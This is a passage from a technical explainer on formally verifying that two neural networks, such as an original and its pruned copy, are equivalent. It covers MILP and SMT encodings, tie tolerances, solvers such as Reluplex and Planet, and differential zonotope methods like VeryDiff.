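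One split on b closes the gap. The relaxation's maximum is 0.2 with b = 1 and 0.1 with b = 0, so the solver never has to split on the neuron. A linear program could avoid even the split on b by first tightening the bounds on e to −0.1 and 0.2. The line would then run from d = 0.1 to d = 0.2, and the first relaxation would give the exact answer. In this example, all the looseness comes from the encoding of the property, not from the networks.

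Making T deeper would change very little. The network ReLU(0.8·ReLU(x)) has two hidden layers and computes the same function as T on this region, so the maximum stays at 0.2 at x = 1. Its added neuron is stable and adds one equation to the program.

### The score for top-k equivalence

For top-k equivalence, the score is

d = t_(k) − t_R,

where t_(k) is T's k-th largest output and t_R is T's output for the class that R ranks first. If d is positive, at least k classes have higher outputs in T than R's choice does, so the property fails. If d is 0 or less, R's choice is among the k highest. A tie in T for the k-th place therefore counts as a pass.

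Suppose R outputs (3, 5, 2), so it picks class 2, and let k = 2. If T outputs (6, 1, 2), its second-largest output is 2 and its output for class 2 is 1, so the score is 2 − 1 = 1, which is a violation. If T outputs (6, 5, 2), the score is 5 − 5 = 0, and if it outputs (2, 9, 4), the score is 4 − 9 = −5. For k = 1 the score can't be negative, because T's largest output is never below its output for the class R picks, so top-1 equivalence holds exactly when the maximum score is 0.

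Both parts of the score depend on how the networks rank their classes, and the ranking changes with x, so the program has to sort the outputs using linear constraints. Kleine Büning and colleagues do this with a permutation matrix, a square table of zeros and ones with exactly one 1 in every row and column. Multiplying a list of outputs by such a matrix reorders the list, and further constraints require the new order to be descending. The first row then picks out the largest output, the second row the next largest, and so on.

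The score uses only R's largest output and T's k largest, so the program needs only the first row for R and the first k rows for T. Let p_j be the entries of R's row and q_ij the entries of T's rows, all of them 0 or 1. The encoding then has four parts:

| Purpose | Constraints |
|---|---|
| Find R's top class | The p_j add up to 1; the selected output, the sum of p_j·r_j, is at least every r_j |
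| Read T's output for that class | t_R = the sum of p_j·t_j |
| Find T's k largest outputs | Each row of q adds up to 1, and no class appears in two rows; t_(i) = the sum over j of q_ij·t_j; t_(1) ≥ t_(2) ≥ … ≥ t_(k) |
| Rule out a larger output among the rest | If class j appears in no row, then t_j ≤ t_(k) |

For the outputs (6, 1, 2) above, R's row is (0, 1, 0), so t_R = 1. T's two rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so t_(1) = 6 and t_(2) = 2. Class 2 appears in neither of T's rows, and its output of 1 is no larger than t_(2).

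A large constant M makes the condition in the last row of the table linear, as it does for a ReLU. The constraint t_j ≤ t_(k) + M·Σ_i q_ij takes effect only when class j appears in no row.

Products such as p_j·t_j multiply two variables, which a linear program does not allow in general. Here one factor is always 0 or 1, so the product is either 0 or t_j. If t_j lies between L and U, a new variable w takes the value of the product under the constraints

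L·p_j ≤ w ≤ U·p_j and t_j − U·(1 − p_j) ≤ w ≤ t_j − L·(1 − p_j).

With p_j = 0, the first pair forces w = 0. With p_j = 1, the second pair forces w = t_j.

The violation score rises with t_(k), so the solver would select T's k largest outputs even without the constraint on T's ranking in the last row of the table. But the score also rises as t_R falls, so without the requirement that R's selected output be at least every r_j, the solver would pick the class that T ranks lowest, even if R does not rank it highest.

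Sorting also needs its own bounds. Suppose three outputs lie between 0 and 4, 1 and 6, and −2 and 3. Interval arithmetic allows every p_j to be 1 at the same time, so it gives the sum of p_j·r_j a range from −2 to 13. Only one p_j is 1, so the true range is much smaller. Kleine Büning and colleagues use the rule that the k-th largest of several variables lies between the k-th largest of their lower bounds and the k-th largest of their upper bounds. Here, the largest output lies between 1 and 6, and the second largest between 0 and 4.

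### Ties in the reference network

Two classes can tie for R's highest output. The constraints then allow the solver to select either class, and it selects the one that makes d larger. Suppose R outputs (4, 4, 1) and T outputs (2, 5, 0). T's highest output is for class 2, which is one of R's tied classes, so the networks could well be returning the same answer. But if the solver selects class 1 as R's choice, the score for k = 1 is 5 − 2 = 3, and the solver reports a counterexample.

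To prevent such false counterexamples, Kleine Büning and colleagues require R's top output to exceed every other output by a small tolerance. They write it as ε, but τ avoids confusion with the ε of epsilon-equivalence. The requirement fits into one inequality per class:

R's selected output ≥ r_j + τ·(1 − p_j).

For the selected class, p_j = 1, which removes the tolerance. The selected output must exceed the output of every other class by at least τ.

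A strict inequality with no tolerance would describe the condition exactly, but MILP solvers don't accept one. Gurobi's support pages explain that a program with strict inequalities may have no optimal solution, and that solvers work with rounded numbers. A small example shows how the optimum can disappear. Let x lie between −1 and 1, and let

R(x) = (x, −x) and T(x) = (x − 0.2, 0.2 − x).

R picks class 1 when x is above 0, and T does so when x is above 0.2. They disagree for every x strictly between 0 and 0.2, where the top-1 score is (0.2 − x) − (x − 0.2) = 0.4 − 2x. The score approaches 0.4 as x approaches 0, but x = 0 is a tie and doesn't count, so there is no maximum for a solver to return.

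With the tolerance, R's lead of 2x must be at least τ, so the smallest allowed x is τ/2 and the maximum violation is 0.4 − τ. For τ = 0.001 the solver returns 0.399, which is close enough for most purposes.

The tolerance can also hide a disagreement completely. If we change the 0.2 in T to 0.0004, the networks disagree only for x between 0 and 0.0004, where R's lead is always below 0.0008. A tolerance of 0.001 excludes all these inputs, and the program reports a maximum of 0, as if the networks were equivalent. A maximum of 0 or less therefore proves top-k equivalence only on inputs where R leads by at least τ. If the region contains no such inputs, the program has no solution, and we can't tell from this whether the networks agree.

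To check whether the tolerance matters in a given region, an engineer can use a separate MILP, containing only R, to find the smallest lead of R's top class over that region. If that lead is at least τ, the tolerance has excluded nothing.

Cheng and colleagues similarly exclude uncertain inputs when they compute maximum resilience. They require the original class to be at least α times as probable as any other. With α = 1.1, they exclude an image that the network classifies as a 5 with probability 0.35 and a 0 with probability 0.34. With α = 1, an input with equal probabilities for all classes could reduce the resilience to zero. Setting α = 1.1 corresponds to a logit lead of about 0.095. A tolerance of τ = 0.001 is far smaller and requires the top class to be only about 0.1% more probable than the next.

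A definition can also settle ties by a fixed rule. In the dissertation, Kleine Büning defines top-1 equivalence so that the first of several tied classes counts as the network's choice. The result for a tied input then depends on the order of the classes. To avoid this, the dissertation's definition of top-k equivalence requires R's top class to be unique, as the MILP does.

### What the score loses without softmax

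Because the program compares logits, Kleine Büning accepts that it cannot be used to reason about exact probabilities. He still calls the encoding exact for the equivalence properties that the dissertation introduces. The claim holds for top-1 and top-k equivalence, which depend only on the order of the outputs, but it holds for epsilon-equivalence of classifiers only if ε refers to logits.

A bound on the difference between logits still bounds the difference between probabilities. *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz* (2025) proves that the distance between two lists of probabilities is at most half the distance between their logits, in the Manhattan, Chebyshev and all other p-norms. If the maximal violation in the Chebyshev norm is 0.1, no class probability can differ by more than 0.05. The factor of one half is nearly exact for small differences around a tie. For example, the logits (0, 0) and (0.1,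 −0.1) are 0.1 apart, and they give class 1 probabilities of 0.5 and about 0.5498.

A proof of epsilon-equivalence on logits therefore also holds for the probabilities, but a counterexample on logits may not, because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. An engineer who cares about probabilities can instead maximise the absolute value of (r_i − r_j) − (t_i − t_j) over pairs of classes. This compares the gaps between logits, which determine the probabilities and are unaffected by a common shift.

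### How many 0-1 variables the property adds

Kleine Büning and colleagues found that the number of integer variables seemed to have the largest effect on running time. Most of these variables belong to unstable neurons, but the property adds some of its own. With n outputs, their encodings add the following numbers:

| Property | 0-1 variables | For 10 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon, Manhattan norm | up to n | 10 |
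| Epsilon, Chebyshev norm | up to 2n | 20 |
| Top-1 | 2n | 20 |
| Top-2 | 3n | 30 |
| Top-k | (k + 1)·n | 10·(k + 1) |
| Complete sorting of both output lists | 2n² | 200 |

The last row is the number that the program would need if it encoded every row of the matrices. The digit classifier with hidden layers of 32 and 16 neurons has 48 ReLUs, so together with a pruned copy of the same shape it needs at most 96 variables for neurons, and fewer if some neurons are stable. The property makes up a noticeable part of the program on networks this small, but matters much less on larger networks with ten classes.

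The input region can also add 0-1 variables. A limit on the Chebyshev distance from a cluster's centre adds none, because it only narrows the range of each input. For a limit on the Manhattan distance, Kleine Büning and colleagues reuse their encoding of the absolute value, which has a 0-1 variable for each input whose difference from the centre can take either sign. With 64 pixels, there can be up to 64 of these variables, more than any of the properties above needs for k up to 3. They are unnecessary because the distance only has to stay below a limit, which the two inequalities that suffice for minimising an absolute value can enforce.

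The top-k score could also be encoded with fewer variables. Cheng and colleagues express that a class is not among the k highest by using one 0-1 variable per class to select k classes with outputs at least as high. A maximising program can similarly select k classes and require d ≤ t_j − t_R for each of them. Because the solver maximises d, it selects T's k largest outputs, and d reaches t_(k) − t_R. This takes n variables for T for any k, so top-3 equivalence with ten classes adds 20 variables instead of 40. Fewer variables don't guarantee a faster search, because the speed also depends on how tight the relaxation is.

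For top-1 equivalence, an engineer can avoid the property's 0-1 variables by solving a separate program for each ordered pair of classes. The program for classes i and j requires R to rank class i first by at least τ, and maximises t_j − t_i. Ten classes give 90 such programs. If none has a positive maximum, the networks are top-1 equivalent, apart from near-ties in R. Unlike the single top-1 score, these maxima can be negative. If they are all negative, the absolute value of the one closest to zero is the smallest lead in T of R's top class over any other class.

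## The case for a yes-or-no answer

A large part of the maximising program exists only to measure the violation. The program needs 0-1 variables to sort the outputs, constants to bound them, and a tolerance to exclude near-ties. An engineer who only wants to know whether the test network T can replace the reference network R doesn't need the measurement. A satisfiability solver checks this directly and can stop at the first counterexample.

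### Equivalence as a formula

Eleftheriadis and colleagues join three statements into one formula: r is R's output on x, t is T's output on the same x, and r and t violate the equivalence property. If the formula is unsatisfiable, R and T are equivalent; otherwise, the value of x in any satisfying assignment is a counterexample.

For networks with n outputs, the parts look like this:

| Part | Formula |
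|---|---|
| A ReLU with input s and output y | (s ≥ 0 and y = s) or (s < 0 and y = 0) |
| Exact equivalence fails | r_1 ≠ t_1 or … or r_n ≠ t_n |
| Epsilon-equivalence fails, Manhattan norm | abs(r_1 − t_1) + … + abs(r_n − t_n) ≥ ε |
| Epsilon-equivalence fails, Chebyshev norm | abs(r_1 − t_1) ≥ ε or … or abs(r_n − t_n) ≥ ε |
| R ranks class i first | r_i > r_j for every class j before i, and r_i ≥ r_j for every class j after i |
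| Top-1 equivalence fails | For some i and j that differ, R ranks i first and T ranks j first |

Eleftheriadis and colleagues require the distance to stay strictly below ε, so a distance of exactly ε counts as a violation. Changing ≥ to > in the condition for a violation allows the distance to equal ε.

The "or" in the ReLU formula replaces the 0-1 variable and the big-M constants, so the formula needs no bounds m and M. It is correct for any s, even if the input region is unbounded.

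Strict inequalities need no tolerance either. A MILP with a tolerance of 0.001 misses every disagreement between the earlier pair R(x) = (x, −x) and T(x) = (x − 0.0004, 0.0004 − x). The formula for "R ranks class 1 first and T ranks class 2 first" simplifies to 0 ≤ x < 0.0004, and a solver can return x = 0.0002. At x = 0, R's two outputs tie, and the tie goes to class 1 because it comes first. Using > throughout would exclude only this tie.

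A small proof shows how the solver uses the "or". The earlier worked pair was R(x) = ReLU(x) − 0.5·ReLU(x − 1) and T(x) = 0.8·ReLU(x), with x between 0 and 2. For ε = 0.25, there are two cases for the neuron ReLU(x − 1) and two for the sign of the difference e = r − t:

| Neuron | Difference e | Violation | It would require | Contradiction with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive, x < 1 | 0.2x | e ≥ 0.25 | x ≥ 1.25 | x < 1 |
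| Inactive, x < 1 | 0.2x | e ≤ −0.25 | x ≤ −1.25 | x ≥ 0 |
| Active, x ≥ 1 | 0.5 − 0.3x | e ≥ 0.25 | x ≤ 0.83 | x ≥ 1 |
| Active, x ≥ 1 | 0.5 − 0.3x | e ≤ −0.25 | x ≥ 2.5 | x ≤ 2 |

None of the four cases has a solution, so the networks are equivalent at ε = 0.25. At ε = 0.15, the first case only requires x ≥ 0.75, so the solver can return x = 0.8 and skip the other three.

### How the solvers search

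An SMT solver combines a SAT solver with an arithmetic solver. The SAT solver chooses which side of each "or" holds, and the arithmetic solver checks whether the chosen linear constraints have a common solution. With n ReLUs there can be 2^n combinations to try. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) reports that this approach is practical only for very small networks.

Their own solver, Reluplex, delays the choices. It extends the simplex method, the standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex starts with values that satisfy the equations but may break the variables' bounds, then repairs one variable at a time. Reluplex uses separate variables for each ReLU's input and output, and also allows the output to temporarily differ from the ReLU of the input.

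Katz and colleagues demonstrate this on a network with two hidden neurons whose output always equals its input. To find an input between 0 and 1 with an output of at least 0.5, Reluplex first sets the output to 0.5. One neuron must then output 0.5, but its input is still 0, so Reluplex raises that input to 0.5 and adjusts the network's input to match. All constraints now hold, and Reluplex has not split any neuron into cases.

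Reluplex can stop at any valid solution, so it leaves out the second phase of simplex, which moves from a valid solution to the best one. It splits a neuron only after repairing it five times. It also keeps tightening the bounds, and splitting about 10% of the neurons was often enough to determine whether each of the others was active or inactive.

Katz and colleagues compared Reluplex with general-purpose solvers on two aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs each. They ran eight queries, each a search for an input that raises one output to at least a given value. Such an input always existed. With four hours per query, Reluplex solved all eight, Gurobi three, Yices and MathSAT two each, and Z3 and CVC4 none. Katz and colleagues think the general SMT solvers did badly because they lack direct support for ReLUs and use exact arithmetic, which is usually at least ten times slower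 than floating-point arithmetic. MILP can do better than Gurobi did here, since Tjeng and colleagues later used it with tighter bounds to beat Reluplex's times by a wide margin.

The solver Planet, described in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017), chooses phases from the start, using a SAT solver to assign a phase to one neuron after another. Before each new choice, a linear program checks whether the phases chosen so far can occur together, using the triangle relaxation for the undecided neurons. If they can't, Planet discards every assignment that includes them. The triangle depends on the bounds m and M, so these are still useful for speed even though the formula doesn't need them.

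*A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) points out a drawback of Planet, which returns a counterexample only after assigning a phase to every neuron. Reluplex, by contrast, can stop as soon as its current values satisfy all the constraints.

Both solvers also learn from conflicts. Suppose a solver has chosen phases for eight neurons and reaches a contradiction that follows from only two of those choices, neuron 2 being active and neuron 5 being inactive. The solver can add the clause "neuron 2 is inactive or neuron 5 is active", which rules out a quarter of all phase combinations.

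To find short clauses, Ehlers gives each chosen phase a slack variable, which measures how far the phase's constraints must be relaxed for the linear program to have a solution. The program minimises a weighted sum of the slacks. Planet then forbids slack for the neuron that needed the most and solves the program again, repeating this until there is no solution. The neurons without slack are enough to explain the conflict.

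Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, also tightens bounds and splits ReLUs into their two phases. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) connects it to the SAT solver CaDiCaL. When Marabou finds that a case has no solution, the combined tool identifies the phase choices that led to the contradiction and turns them into a clause. It also writes a proof that a separate program can check.

*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses clauses from one query in later queries on the same network that have a smaller input region or a stricter output condition. An engineer who raises ε step by step to find the size of the violation could therefore keep the clauses from earlier queries, because any violation of at least 0.3 is also at least 0.2.

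In *MUC-G4*, Li and Li (2025) aim to prove a property of a network again after pruning or quantisation. They reduce each contradiction in the original network to a minimal set of phase choices, then check whether that set is still contradictory in the compressed copy. An engineer who cares only about that property might not need an equivalence check.

NeuralSAT, one of the tools in the 2026 verification competition, also uses conflict learning. Ladner and colleagues describe it as a solver that shares Z3's basic design and needs no tuning for individual benchmarks. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the Reluplex approach to convolutional networks.

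*Just-In-Time Piecewise-Linear Semantics for ReLU-type Networks* (2025) applies splitting on demand to equivalence checking. Its algorithm divides the input region only where one of the networks still has an undecided neuron. Once both networks are linear on a piece, the algorithm compares their coefficients. If the coefficients are equal, the networks agree on that piece. Otherwise, it uses a linear program to look for an input on which they differ. Each network has finitely many neurons, so the search eventually ends with a proof of exact equivalence or a counterexample.

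### Binarised networks

Binarised networks can be checked without an arithmetic solver, because their weights and the values passed between layers are all 1 or −1. Each neuron adds up its weighted inputs, scales the sum, and outputs its sign. *Verifying Properties of Binarized Deep Neural Networks* (Narodytska, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues, 2017) translates these steps into Boolean logic.

For example, a neuron might output 1 if x1 + x2 − x3 ≥ 0.4. The sum can only be −3, −1, 1 or 3, so rounding the threshold up to 1 doesn't change the output. The neuron is therefore equivalent to a counting rule that outputs 1 exactly when at least two of these three statements are true: x1 = 1, x2 = 1, x3 = −1.

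For neurons with many inputs, the encoding builds up the count one statement at a time. For each i and j, a true-or-false variable represents whether at least j of the first i statements are true. This variable is true if at least j of the first i − 1 statements are true, or if at least j − 1 of them are true and statement i is also true. A neuron with 100 inputs and a threshold of 50 needs at most 5,000 such variables, whereas a list of all input combinations would have 2^100 entries.

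The equivalence formula is satisfied by a valid input x that the first network assigns to class o1 and the second to class o2, where o1 ≠ o2. Narodytska and colleagues also suggest using the formula to compare different orders of preprocessing steps. For example, it can compare the same network's outputs when an image is blurred before or after it is rotated.

They tested the encoding on robustness, not equivalence. They used three sets of digit images and three perturbation sizes, with 200 queries for each combination. The SAT solver settled more queries than an integer linear programming solver did on the same network in all nine combinations. On plain MNIST digits with the smallest perturbation, the SAT solver settled 180 queries and the integer programming solver settled 130. This is good evidence for using SAT on binarised networks, but Eleftheriadis and colleagues note that few applications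 use such networks.

### When any difference is a bug

Engineers also need only a yes-or-no answer when checking two programs or circuits that should compute exactly the same function. If a chip returns a wrong bit, the design needs fixing whether the error is large or small.

*EquivFusion* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) checks hardware designs this way. The tool accepts descriptions at several levels, from PyTorch code to lists of logic gates. It connects two designs to the same inputs and compares their outputs, a construction that hardware engineers call a miter. It then translates the miter into a formula for a SAT or SMT solver.

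In one example, a solver compared a PyTorch dot product with a circuit of logic gates, using vectors of two 8-bit integers. It proved them equivalent with 8-bit outputs but found a counterexample with 32-bit outputs, because the circuit extends the sign of intermediate results differently from PyTorch. Sign extension affects only the higher bits, so the 8-bit check could not reveal the difference.

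In another example, the solver proved that a bubble sort in C++ and a circuit that uses a different sorting algorithm always give the same result. The circuit sorts eight 8-bit numbers, so there are 2^64 possible inputs, far too many to test. These designs are still much smaller than a neural network. Zhu and colleagues intend the tool for arithmetic modules.

Quantised networks compute with fixed-width numbers, so a formula over strings of bits can describe them exactly, including rounding and overflow. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) uses such formulas and notes that their satisfiability problem is NP-complete. A solution is therefore quick to check, but no known method always finds one quickly.

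Solvers can also find software bugs that random tests miss. *The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) examines 6,988 GPU programs that AI agents wrote to speed up neural network operations. All had passed a comparison with reference code on random inputs. The paper's tool, Dirigo, uses the solver Z3 to search all possible inputs for one on which a program and its reference code differ in a chosen output entry. Dirigo found 600 faulty programs and proved another 1,646 correct for every output entry.

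One of the faulty programs left half the values out of a sum. The sum was usually a large negative number, which the next operation turned into almost zero, so the mistake rarely showed. In 400,000 sampled outputs, the error never exceeded 0.0005, which is below the 0.01 that the random test tolerated.

Dirigo treats floating-point numbers as exact real numbers, so its proofs are not bit-exact. Biberstein and colleagues partly want this, since a correct faster program may round differently. But it also means Dirigo can't detect numerically unstable programs.

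For whole language models, solvers have so far checked only parts of the computation. The tool in *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* matches two implementations operation by operation. It checks matching rules with an SMT solver where possible, and with random tests where an operation is too complex to express as a formula. The tool found eight new issues that developers later confirmed, but matches based on random tests are not proven. *Axon* (2026) uses SMT on a smaller scale, to check whether two neighbouring operations can be swapped without affecting the result.

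### What Z3 could settle for ReLU networks

Eleftheriadis and colleagues gave their formulas to Z3, one of the two solvers that had failed on all eight collision-avoidance queries. They first compared networks with identical copies of themselves, and Z3 proved equivalence every time. This took 0.04 seconds for the smallest networks and up to 1,581 seconds for one with 5.6 million parameters. The time grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters and hardly depended on the property being checked. Z3 probably matched the two identical halves of the formula without searching through cases.

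Checking two different networks was much harder. The table shows the results for eight pairs of bit-string classifiers, where one network in each pair has one hidden layer and the other has two. "Yes" means that Z3 proved equivalence, "no" means that it found a counterexample, and a dash means that it ran out of memory or reached the ten-minute limit.

| ReLUs in both networks | Exact | Manhattan, ε = 5 | Chebyshev, ε = 10 | Top-1 |
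|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | No, 0.04 s | Yes, 35 s | Yes, 48 s | No, 0.23 s |
| 40 | No, 0.08 s | No, 0.20 s | Yes, 157 s | No, 0.4 s |
| 65 | No, 0.12 s | Yes, 385 s | Yes, 531 s | Yes, 182 s |
| 90 | No, 0.19 s | No, 245 s | – | No, 86 s |
| 160 | No, 0.35 s | – | – | No, 240 s |
| 230 | No, 0.5 s | – | – | No, 450 s |
| 300 | No, 0.75 s | – | – | – |
| 420 | No, 1.13 s | – | – | – |

Z3 proved nothing for pairs with more than 65 ReLUs. These networks are also easy to check exhaustively if only actual bit strings count as inputs, because a computer can run both networks on all 1,024 possible 10-bit strings in well under a second.

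Counterexamples were easier to find, even in larger networks. For five pairs of MNIST classifiers with up to 600 ReLUs, Z3 found one within two minutes for 14 of 15 epsilon and top-1 queries and ran out of memory on the other.

Once the solver finds one counterexample, it can ignore every combination of phases it has not yet tried, but to prove equivalence it has to rule out all of them. Counterexamples can also be very common. Two separately trained networks give slightly different outputs on almost every input, so nearly any input disproves exact equivalence. The short times in the "Exact" column are therefore weak evidence of how well Z3 searches.

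Eleftheriadis and colleagues then tried to create an equivalent pair. They copied their smallest MNIST classifier, which has 10 hidden neurons and 7,960 parameters, and changed one parameter. Z3 proved each of the two epsilon properties in 30 seconds but could not decide top-1 equivalence in ten minutes. The copy may well choose a different class on a few images that are close to a tie, but such images are hard to find. When they changed two parameters, Z3 could not decide any of the three properties.

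A person can bound the difference in this example by hand. Pixels lie between 0 and 1, so changing one first-layer weight by δ changes one neuron's sum, and its output, by at most δ. Each logit then changes by at most δ times the size of the weight connecting it to that neuron. If two first-layer weights change, the total change in a logit is at most the sum of the two bounds. Z3 can't easily use this argument, because the formula describes the two networks separately and has no variable for the difference between matching neurons.

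## The case for tracking differences layer by layer

The MILP of Kleine Büning and colleagues and the SMT formula of Eleftheriadis and colleagues both describe R and T separately, so neither uses the fact that a pruned or rounded copy usually has almost the same weights as the original. Differential verification uses this similarity by pairing each neuron of T with the neuron in the same position in R and bounding how far apart their values can be.

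### Two identical copies

The problem appears even with one neuron. Let R(x) = T(x) = ReLU(x), with x between −1 and 1. The two outputs are always equal, but at x = 0 the linear relaxation allows each output to be anything from 0 to 0.5. One copy can therefore output 0 while the other outputs 0.5, so a solver can't prove equivalence for any ε below 0.5 from the relaxation alone.

The solver can close the gap with one split, into the cases x ≤ 0 and x ≥ 0. In each case, the recomputed bounds show that both neurons are stable, so both copies output 0 in the first case and x in the second. If the solver doesn't recompute the bounds, it also has to split on the second neuron. In a larger network, the same gap can open at every pair of unstable neurons, and each further split can double the number of cases.

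We can bound the difference without a split. Both neurons receive the same sum, and ReLU never moves two numbers further apart, so the outputs are equal. If we change T to ReLU(0.99x), the sums differ by 0.01x, so the outputs differ by at most 0.01, while the relaxation's maximum is still 0.5.

When the two networks are bounded separately, their errors also accumulate from layer to layer. According to Teuber and colleagues, this is why early work on equivalence found it inefficient to join the two networks into one and run an ordinary verifier on the result.

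### How a difference passes through a layer

Paulsen and colleagues introduced differential verification in 2020 with the tool ReluDiff, and followed it the same year with NeuroDiff, which uses finer approximations. Both tools analyze R and T together, layer by layer.

Let p be the list of outputs of one layer of R, q the outputs of the same layer of T, and Δ = p − q. The next layer has weights W_R and biases b_R in R, and W_T and b_T in T. Its sums differ by

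(W_R·p + b_R) − (W_T·q + b_T) = W_R·Δ + (W_R − W_T)·q + (b_R − b_T).

The first term on the right carries the previous layer's difference forward. The other two add the difference caused by the changed weights and biases. At the input, Δ is 0 because both networks receive the same x.

For example, suppose a weight is 0.8 in R and 0.75 in T, the incoming value q lies between 0 and 2, and Δ lies between −0.1 and 0.1. Δ contributes between −0.08 and 0.08 to the new difference, and the changed weight contributes between 0 and 0.1, so the new difference lies between −0.08 and 0.18. If we know only the separate ranges, 0 to 1.68 in R and 0 to 1.5 in T, the difference could lie anywhere from −1.5 to 1.68.

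The ReLU comes next. Let s be the sum in R, t the sum in T, and d = s − t. The difference ReLU(s) − ReLU(t) always lies between 0 and d. If s = 3 and t = 1, the difference equals d, which is 2. If s = 3 and t = −1, d is 4 but the outputs differ by only 3. If both sums are negative, the outputs are equal.

A tool that stored only a smallest and a largest value for each difference would miss cancellations. For example, two neurons might have differences of 0.1x and −0.1x, with x between −1 and 1. If the next layer adds them, the true total is 0, but adding their ranges gives −0.2 to 0.2. ReluDiff and NeuroDiff therefore use symbolic intervals, which bound each difference from below and above by linear functions of the input. Neither tool can check whether two classifiers choose the same class. NeuroDiff's code also checks only one output at a time, usually the one for the predicted class.

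### Differential zonotopes

VeryDiff, the tool that Teuber and colleagues presented in 2024, uses zonotopes instead of symbolic intervals. A zonotope is the set of all points c + G·u, where c is a fixed centre, G is a fixed matrix, and each entry of u can independently take any value from −1 to 1. Every coordinate is a constant plus a weighted sum of the entries of u, so its range is easy to compute. For example, 3 + 2u₁ − u₂ ranges from 0 to 6.

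A layer's weights and biases turn one zonotope into another without any error. An unstable ReLU does not, so the method approximates it. For a sum s between m and M, it uses the slope λ = M/(M − m) and places the output between the parallel lines λs and λ(s − m). The upper line is the top edge of the triangle from the linear relaxation, but the lower line runs partly below the triangle. A new variable u gives the position between the two lines. For ReLU(x) with x = u₁ between −1 and 1, the output becomes

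0.25 + 0.5u₁ + 0.25u₂.

If we send the two identical copies through separately, each gets its own error variable. The difference between the copies is then 0.25u₂ − 0.25u₃, which ranges from −0.5 to 0.5. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) work through a similar example with a looser approximation of the ReLU and get −1 to 1.

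VeryDiff avoids this by computing three zonotopes in parallel, one for R, one for T and one for the difference. They share their variables, so a given input corresponds to the same values of u in all three. The difference zonotope starts at 0 and passes through the weights by the formula above. At a ReLU, its update depends on whether each of the two neurons is always negative, always positive or unstable:

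| Neuron in R | Neuron in T | Difference after the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | 0 |
| Negative | Positive | −t |
| Positive | Negative | s |
| Positive | Positive | d |
| Unstable | Negative | R's approximated output |
| Negative | Unstable | Minus T's approximated output |
| Unstable | Positive | d + max(0, −s), approximated |
| Positive | Unstable | d − max(0, −t), approximated |
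| Unstable | Unstable | A value between 0 and d, approximated |

The last three cases each add a new error variable to the difference zonotope. In the final case, VeryDiff uses two parallel lines that enclose every value between 0 and d. If d lies between −0.01 and 0.01, the lines are 0.5d − 0.005 and 0.5d + 0.005, so the new difference stays between −0.01 and 0.01. The error's size depends on the range of d, not on the ranges of s and t, so the difference between two neurons can be tightly bounded even when their values are large and uncertain.

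After the last layer, VeryDiff computes the range of each output difference. If every range lies between −ε and ε, the networks are epsilon-equivalent in the Chebyshev norm. The largest absolute value in these ranges is an upper bound on the maximal violation, but the true maximum may be much smaller.

If the upper bound is too high, VeryDiff cuts the input box in half and repeats the calculation on each half. To choose where to cut, it estimates how strongly each input affects the outputs, both directly and through the errors at unstable neurons.

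### What the difference zonotope adds

To measure the gain, Teuber and colleagues ran VeryDiff with and without the difference zonotope. Without it, the tool subtracts T's zonotope from R's at the end. The table shows how many equivalence queries each version proved, with a limit of two minutes per query.

| Networks and property | Queries | Proved with the difference zonotope | Proved without |
|---|---|---|---|
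| Collision avoidance, 5–30% of neurons pruned, ε = 0.05 | 306 | 150 | 149 |
| MNIST, 5% of neurons pruned, ε = 1 | 701 | 352 | 23 |
| MNIST, 21% or 51% of weights pruned, then retrained, ε = 1 | 3,200 | 484 | 106 |
| MNIST, 5% of neurons pruned, top-1 | 1,199 | 885 | 895 |
| MNIST, 21% or 51% of weights pruned, then retrained, top-1 | 2,400 | 1,401 | 1,433 |

For epsilon-equivalence, the difference zonotope helped greatly on MNIST but hardly at all on the collision-avoidance networks. On MNIST, the version without it proved nothing for the larger input regions. The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs, so repeatedly splitting the input box soon produces boxes small enough that even the separate bounds are tight. An MNIST image has 784 inputs, so splitting one at a time makes little progress.

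The third row matters for compression in practice because retraining changes many weights at once. The difference zonotope still more than quadrupled the number of proofs there, but VeryDiff left about three quarters of those 3,200 queries undecided even with it.

### Why top-1 equivalence gains nothing

The last two rows of the table show a small loss. To check top-1 equivalence, VeryDiff solves a linear program for every ordered pair of classes k and j. The program requires R to rank class k first, links the three zonotopes so that R's outputs equal T's outputs plus the difference, and maximises T's output for j minus its output for k. If no pair has a positive maximum, the networks are top-1 equivalent on that box. The linear program resembles the MILP for a pair of classes, but it has no 0-1 variables because it uses zonotopes that over-approximate the networks. A positive maximum may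 therefore be spurious, so VeryDiff runs both networks on the input the program found.

A bound on the difference rarely helps this program. Suppose R's and T's leads of class k over class j differ by at most 0.3. R picks class k whenever its lead is at least 0, but T's lead could then be as low as −0.3, so the bound still allows T to pick class j. The same is true of any bound that allows T's lead to be even slightly smaller than R's. Teuber and colleagues conclude that this limitation applies to differential verification in general, whatever shapes a tool uses for its bounds.

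The extra zonotope also takes time to compute. The version that used it was typically slower on top-1 queries that both versions solved, and it could examine fewer pieces of the input region within the time limit.

### Requiring agreement only where R is confident

The bound becomes useful if R's top class must lead by a clear margin. If R's lead is at least 0.6 and the leads differ by at most 0.3, T's lead is at least 0.3 and T picks the same class. Teuber and colleagues therefore propose δ-top-1 equivalence, which requires T to choose the same class as R on every input where R gives its top class a softmax probability of at least δ, with δ between 0.5 and 1.

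The softmax condition isn't linear, but it implies a linear one. If class i has probability at least δ, every other class j has at most 1 − δ, so class i is at least δ/(1 − δ) times as probable. As in the resilience program of Cheng and colleagues, this means that the logits satisfy

z_i − z_j ≥ ln(δ/(1 − δ)).

For δ = 0.9, the right side is ln 9, or about 2.2. VeryDiff can use the same linear programs as before, with the added requirement that R's lead over every other class is at least 2.2. T's top class then matches R's as long as their leads differ by no more than 2.2. At δ = 0.5, the required lead is 0, so the linear programs are the same as for ordinary top-1 equivalence.

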